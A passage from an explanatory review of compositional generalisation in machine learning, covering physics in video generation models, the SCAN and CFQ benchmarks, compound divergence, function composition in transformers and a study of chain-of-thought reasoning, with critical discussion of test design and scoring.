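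This rule needs no trained probe, but it measures only velocity. If a ball turned into a square of the same colour and kept moving correctly, the error would stay near zero.

### What more data and larger models improved

The table shows some of the errors for constant motion.

| Videos measured | Velocity error |
|---|---|
| The simulator's own | 0.010 |
| Trained range, 22.5 million parameters, 30,000 training videos | 0.022 |
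| Trained range, 310 million parameters, 3 million training videos | 0.012 |
| Outside the trained range, same large model and training set | 0.427 |

The largest of these models is almost as accurate as the measurement allows within the trained range, but its error is about 36 times as large outside it. More data didn't reliably reduce the error outside the range. For a model with 89.5 million parameters, that error was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. A 456-million-parameter model did no better.

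Kang and colleagues conclude that scaling alone isn't enough for a video model to discover physical laws. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because their larger training sets contained more videos from the same range of speeds and sizes. Sethi and colleagues' larger image sets likewise repeated values already in the smaller ones. A bigger collection of real videos would usually cover a wider range of speeds too, and these experiments don't test how much that would help.

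### Do the models copy the nearest training case?

Kang and colleagues tested unfamiliar speeds by training a video model on balls moving at 1.0 to 1.25 and at 3.75 to 4.0, with nothing in between. When the opening frames showed a ball at an intermediate speed, the generated ball tended to speed up or slow down towards one of the trained ranges. This breaks the law of inertia, which every training video obeyed.

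The models interpolated correctly for most of the missing speeds when the gap was narrower. Adding some intermediate speeds back also helped, even with the total number of videos fixed. For collisions, errors stayed small when trained combinations of velocities surrounded the withheld ones, and grew large outside that region. But the wide gap for constant motion shows that lying between trained values isn't enough to ensure accurate predictions.

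In another experiment, Kang and colleagues trained models on balls moving at speeds from 2.5 to 4.0 and tested them on speeds from 1.0 to 2.5. When every training ball moved left to right, the generated balls kept that direction but moved too fast. When the training set also included mirror images of the videos, some slow balls suddenly reversed direction. Kang and colleagues suggest the model treats the reversed videos as the closest match, which they call "case-based" generalisation.

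For a ball moving at 1.0, the training videos closest in velocity show a ball moving in the same direction. The nearest trained speed in that direction is 1.5 away, while the nearest in the opposite direction is 3.5 away. The reversed videos may still be closer in appearance, since a slow ball hardly moves in three frames. Mirroring also changes the kind of test, because it puts 1.0 in a wide gap between −2.5 and 2.5 rather than outside the trained range. The reversals are good evidence that the model hasn't learned inertia, but it may be doing something more complicated than looking up the nearest video.

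#### Which property wins?

Kang and colleagues also made pairs of properties conflict. In one test, they trained on red balls and blue squares, then showed the model the opening frames of a blue ball. The ball turned into a square immediately after those frames. A red square likewise turned into a ball, and there were no exceptions in 1,400 tests. By comparing other pairs, they ranked the properties by how strongly each one determines what the model copies:

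colour > size > velocity > shape

This failure is concept memorisation in video. It occurs even though the opening frames show the correct shape and objects in the training videos never change shape.

The test is also very hard because only two of the four combinations appear in training, so colour predicts shape perfectly. In the small-blue-circle experiment, the correlation between colour and size is only −0.5.

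The ranking may also depend on the values chosen. Changing a ball's colour changes all its pixels, while a ball and a square of similar width differ only near the corners. Colour would then have the stronger concept signal. Park and colleagues found that changing the contrast could reverse the order in which their image model learned concepts. Repeating the video test with two similar shades of red would show whether colour still ranks first.

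### New groups of falling objects

To test generalisation to new combinations of objects, Kang and colleagues used PHYRE, a simulator in which balls, bars, jars and other objects fall and collide. Each scene contains a red ball and four of eight other types of object, which gives 70 possible groups. They trained models on 6, 30 or 60 groups, with 100,000 videos of each, and tested them on 10 groups withheld from all training.

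The objects were too irregular and too similar in colour for the velocity rule to work, so people judged whether each generated video broke the laws of physics. The table also gives the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which compares features of generated and real videos much as FID does for images. Lower values are better in every column.

| Training groups | Abnormal, trained groups | Abnormal, withheld groups | FVD, trained groups | FVD, withheld groups |
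|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% | 18.2 | 22.1 |
| 30 | 3% | 18% | 19.5 | 19.7 |
| 60 | 2% | 10% | 17.6 | 18.7 |

The model learned its trained groups in all three cases, so incomplete training doesn't explain the 67%. Longer training can't explain the improvement either, because the number of training steps was fixed. But the number of different videos rose with the number of groups, so the experiment doesn't fully separate their effects. Model size also mattered. With 60 groups, the 89.5-million-parameter model produced abnormal videos for 24% of withheld cases, compared with 10% for the 456-million-parameter model.

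FVD would have missed much of the problem. With 30 training groups, its values for trained and withheld groups are almost equal, although people found six times as many abnormal videos in the withheld groups.

Even in the hardest test, the withheld groups recombine pairs of objects that the model has seen together. The eight types of object form 28 pairs, each group of four contains six pairs, and Kang and colleagues chose the six training groups to cover all 28. The test is much easier with 60 training groups. Swapping one object in a withheld group produces 16 other groups, of which at most nine can also be withheld, so at least seven training groups differ from it by a single object.

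A model can also generate a video that looks plausible but doesn't match the simulator. For example, if a ball is one pixel too wide to fit through a gap, the opening frame may not show clearly whether it will pass. A mismatch in such a case is weak evidence that the model has the wrong physics.

### Physics in pretrained video models

Large video models train on far more varied material, and researchers disagree about how well they reproduce physics. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) reports that Veo 3, Google's video model, generated sequences of a basketball bouncing downstairs that respect gravity and conserve momentum. *World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that current models capture patterns that accompany physical behaviour, such as objects falling, but do not enforce physical laws.

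These views are compatible. A model could generate a convincing video of a bouncing basketball because its training data contain many bouncing balls, and still fail when the ball moves at an unusual speed. A good video of a familiar event therefore can't show whether the model would also get an unfamiliar one right.

A text prompt adds another difficulty. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a model may show an apple falling simply because the prompt describes it. Kang and colleagues avoid this by giving the model only the opening frames.

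Benchmarks for these models mostly test whether a video looks physically right. *Towards World Simulator* tests physical common sense with 160 text prompts. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a video one point for each of five laws it obeys, including that objects don't float and don't pass through each other. This score helps find gross errors, but a video of a ball moving 10% too fast could easily get full marks.

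### Learning "jump" without learning "jump twice"

Researchers had used withheld combinations to test language models before diffusion models became common. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each with one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump left" means a left turn followed by a jump, and "jump thrice" means three jumps. The network receives the command as its condition and generates the actions, and a program determines the correct answer.

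They trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one word at a time, and compared 180 designs. The table shows the best design for each test and the design that did best overall.

| Test commands | Best for this test | Best overall |
|---|---|---|
| A random 20% of all commands | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Commands needing 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% | 13.8% |
| "Turn left" in longer commands, after training on it alone | 90.3% | 90.0% |
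| "Jump" in longer commands, after training on it alone | 1.2% | 0.08% |

In the last two tests, the networks trained on every command that used the other verbs. They saw "walk twice", "run twice" and "jump", but couldn't carry out "jump twice".

"Turn left" was much easier because the training set included left turns in many other commands, such as "walk left", but included the jump action only by itself. Even the successful network made odd mistakes. In a typical run, it got "jump right and turn left twice" right but failed on "jump right and turn left".

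The random split shows how misleading coverage can be for text. With 2% of commands in training, the best overall network got about 54% of the others right, and with 4% it got about 93%. Although the test commands were new, many joined two shorter commands with "and" or "after", and every shorter command needed for the 2% test also appeared in training, eight times on average.

#### Is the "jump" test fair?

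Lake and Baroni concede that the training data might give a network no evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, so they added some longer "jump" commands to the training set. With 8 different examples, accuracy on the remaining commands was 38.3%. It rose to 77.8% with 16 examples and 88.4% with 32. The networks could generalise, but they needed many more examples than a rule such as "do x twice" should require.

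Other researchers argued in *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalisation. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) introduced tests that rearrange familiar words, as in "jump around right", so that no word is as isolated as "jump" was. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), that paper found considerably more evidence of systematic generalisation but still concluded that the networks don't learn compositionally.

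*Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports that a network with a different architecture did substantially better on SCAN than other recurrent networks. The original result is therefore best read as a finding about standard recurrent networks trained on these commands.

### Compound divergence

Choosing one word to withhold is somewhat arbitrary, and it can change how often words appear as well as how they combine. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) devised a way to measure both changes. They call the basic elements of a sentence "atoms" and the ways of combining them "compounds". A good test keeps atoms about equally common in the training and test data and makes the compounds as different as possible.

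Let pₖ be the share of element k in the training set and qₖ its share in the test set. Their similarity is

C_α = Σₖ pₖ^α · qₖ^(1−α)

This is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with nothing in common. The two divergences are

atom divergence = 1 − C₀.₅, calculated over atoms

compound divergence = 1 − C₀.₁, calculated over compounds

Suppose a set of questions uses two patterns, "Who …?" and "Did …?", and two verbs. Each compound combines one pattern with one verb.

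| Compound | Training share | Test share |
|---|---|---|
| "Who" with "direct" | 49% | 0% |
| "Did" with "produce" | 49% | 0% |
| "Who" with "produce" | 1% | 50% |
| "Did" with "direct" | 1% | 50% |

Each pattern and each verb makes up half of its kind in both sets, so the atom divergence is 0. For the compounds,

1 − 2 × 0.01^0.1 × 0.5^0.9 ≈ 1 − 2 × 0.631 × 0.536 ≈ 0.32

Without the two rare compounds in training, the compound divergence would be 1. Including them in 2% of the training examples cuts it to 0.32. An α of 0.5 would have given 0.86. Keysers and colleagues chose the lower α because they care more about whether a compound appears in training at all than how often. Their full method also handles compounds of different sizes and reduces double-counting when one compound contains another.

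The same formula is useful for judging image tests. Withholding small blue circles gives a compound divergence of 1 and an atom divergence of about 0.42, because everything in the test set is small and blue, while most of the training set is large and most of it is red. Withholding whole diagonals, as Jeong and colleagues do, gives a compound divergence of 1 and an atom divergence of 0.

#### Results on questions and commands

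Keysers and colleagues built CFQ, a dataset of 239,357 questions, mostly about films and people. A model has to translate each question into a database query. They trained three kinds of model from scratch, both on random splits and on splits with the highest compound divergence they could reach (about 0.7) while keeping atom divergence at or below roughly 0.02.

| Model | CFQ, random | CFQ, high divergence | SCAN, random | SCAN, high divergence |
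|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

Accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. On CFQ, divergence explained between 81% and 88% of the variation in accuracy across splits, while differences in length explained between 11% and 22%. A common mistake was to leave out part of the question, such as "female" in a request for a female film producer.

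The method requires a list of atoms and compounds, which is easy to get when a program generates the questions. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) takes the atoms from the formal answer, which extends the method to text that wasn't generated by a program. For example, "longest" and "river" are atoms, and "longest(river)" is a compound. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) applies the method to a dataset labelled with 97 verb classes and 300 noun classes.

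### Composing functions one step at a time

Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) got a much more positive result in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*. They trained transformers that generate text one token at a time, as large language models do. Each input consists of up to five function names and a string of six symbols. Most experiments use functions that replace each symbol with another.

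For example, one function might add 1 to every digit, with 9 becoming 0, and another might subtract every digit from 9. Applied in that order to 314159, they give 425260 and then 574739. The researchers used a step-by-step format, in which the model writes both results, and a direct format, in which it writes only the last one.

Each of the five positions offers four functions or no change, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 compositions. In the step-by-step format, models trained on about 30 to 100 of these (at most 3.2%) got almost all the others right. But 30 random compositions include each choice at each position about six times, so every function appears with several other functions.

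Models trained on the functions only one at a time couldn't compose them, much as SCAN's networks couldn't use "jump" after seeing it alone. Recurrent networks also failed on the task. If each function always appeared in the same position during training, the models couldn't use it elsewhere. Adding 100 compositions with functions in other positions helped only partly.

In the direct format, the models failed even after training on 2,000 of the 3,125 compositions. A likely reason is that the model has to perform every step in a single pass through its layers. If it applies F in an early layer and G in a later one, it can compute F then G, but it needs another copy of F to compute G then F. In the step-by-step format, it can apply one function, write down the result and start again, so each step is familiar even when the whole sequence is new.

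The direct format did work when one function replaced symbols and the other reordered them. Training on 250 of the 625 such pairs was enough. Ramesh and colleagues speculate that this is easier because one function changes the symbols' values and the other changes their positions.

They also tracked accuracy during training. Models trained on single functions and a few compositions learned short compositions before long ones, which resembles the order Okawa and colleagues found for images. Models trained on 25 random compositions did better on long ones first. The order in which a model learns therefore depends on its training examples as well as the difficulty of the task.

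### Is chain-of-thought reasoning a mirage?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, works only near the training distribution. (This is a different team from the Zhao and colleagues who studied image models in 2018.) They trained models to apply two operations to short strings of letters. F1 moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Applying F1 and then F2 to APPL gives NCCY and then CCYN.

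| Trained on | Tested on | Reasoning correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1–F1, F1–F2, F2–F1 | F2–F2 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1–F2, F2–F1, F2–F2 | F1–F1 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1–F2 | F2–F1 | 0% | 100% |
| F2–F1 | F1–F2 | 0% | 100% |

In the last two rows, the model applies F1 and F2 in the order it learned in training. It still gets the right answer because both orders give the same result. Scoring only the answers would make this look like perfect generalisation.

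The first two rows have the same design as the small blue circle test, with three of four combinations in training. In the first row, whenever F2 comes first in training, F1 follows, so the training examples fit the rule "after F2, apply F1" as well as they fit the intended one. The model gets the first step right but the answer wrong, as one would expect if it had learned that rule.

This also explains why the result doesn't contradict Ramesh and colleagues' success. In their experiments each function had several partners, whereas here F2 had only one when it came first. Sethi and colleagues' image models also improved greatly when each value appeared with more partners. The letter-string experiment is good evidence that writing out steps doesn't make up for a very narrow training set, but it doesn't show that chain-of-thought reasoning in general can't produce new combinations.

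#### Unseen operations, lengths and formats

Some of the other tests are too hard to be informative. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model only on F1 and tested it on F2, it scored 0%. Nothing in the training examples showed what F2 does, so a person with the same examples would fail too.

Length is a fairer test. Models trained only on four-letter strings scored 0% on strings of two, three, five and six letters, because they added or dropped letters to reach four. Preparing the training data so that the model saw a range of lengths improved the results. To test format, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced parts of the prompt, and accuracy fell as they changed more of it. Some of those failures are hard to interpret, since a model can't recover a deleted letter that nothing else in the prompt reveals.

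They also give a theoretical limit on the error:

test error ≤ training error + 2B · Δ + a term that shrinks with more data

B is the largest possible loss, and Δ measures how much the training and test distributions differ, on a scale from 0 to 1. Δ is 1 whenever the training distribution contains none of the test cases. The upper limit is then at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss, so it allows anything from complete success to complete failure. Ramesh and colleagues' models succeeded on withheld compositions where Δ is also 1. The formula is correct, but it can't explain why a model fails on a particular new combination.

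### Can small models stand in for large ones?

In a blog post criticising the work on letter strings, Goedecke notes that it relies on a small transformer trained for the purpose, with about 600,000 parameters. Leading language models are many thousands of times larger, so the result may not apply to them.

Zhao and colleagues partly answered this by finding similar failures in models from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and by fine-tuning two pretrained models on the same tasks.

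| Test after fine-tuning | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained combinations | 100% | 100% |
| New combination of trained operations | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| One step, after training on two | 0% | 0% |
| Three steps, after training on two | 0% | 0.26% |

Size alone therefore doesn't fix the problem when the training examples are this narrow. But the experiment leaves out the main advantage of a large model, the variety of its original training data. Fine-tuning on thousands of nearly identical puzzles may also teach the model to follow their pattern and ignore abilities it already had. Testing the same models with a written explanation of F1 and F2, without fine-tuning, would help separate these possibilities.

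Ramesh and colleagues cite a more general reason for studying small models, the universality hypothesis, which holds that networks of different sizes are likely to learn similar functions from the same data. Even if this is true, the small models in experiments and commercial models are trained on different data. Small models are useful for finding which features of a training set help a model combine operations, but their accuracy on a puzzle is a poor estimate of how well a much larger model reasons.

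Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their letter strings may not capture the ambiguity and variety of natural language, and that hidden training data make it hard to measure how unfamiliar a question is to a commercial model. An open model with searchable training data would allow a better test. Researchers could remove every example of one combination from the data, train models of several sizes and see whether the larger ones fail less often.

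### Checking the output in each medium

| Output | How to check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Actions or letter strings | compare with the program's answer | partial credit can hide failure |
| One or two simulated balls | calculate velocity from pixels | measures only velocity |
| Several irregular simulated objects | ask people whether the motion is possible | possible motion can still be wrong |
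| Video from a text prompt | ask people or a model about specific laws | small errors are hard to see |
| Open-ended prose | ask people or a model about each requested property | judgements differ, and many answers are acceptable |

Exact checking is easiest for formal languages, but the choice of score still matters. On the new combination F1–F1, Zhao and colleagues' model produced a completely correct output only 0.01% of the time. Its average BLEU score, which measures overlap with the correct text and has a maximum of 1, was still 0.69 because the model earned partial credit for the first step.

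Ramesh and colleagues average accuracy over the six symbols in the final string. By the product rule, a score of 90% could mean that only about 53% of whole strings are right. This hardly affects their best results, which are close to perfect.

Open-ended prose is much harder to test. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a language model can write a gloomy story about a wedding after training on gloomy stories and wedding stories, but never on the two combined. No simple rule can decide whether the story is gloomy. The experimenter would also have to remove every gloomy wedding from the training set, including those in stories that use neither word. A model used as the judge could be biased too. If most weddings in its training data are happy, it may rate a gloomy one as cheerful, just as a probe that has seen only small red circles may call a small blue one red.
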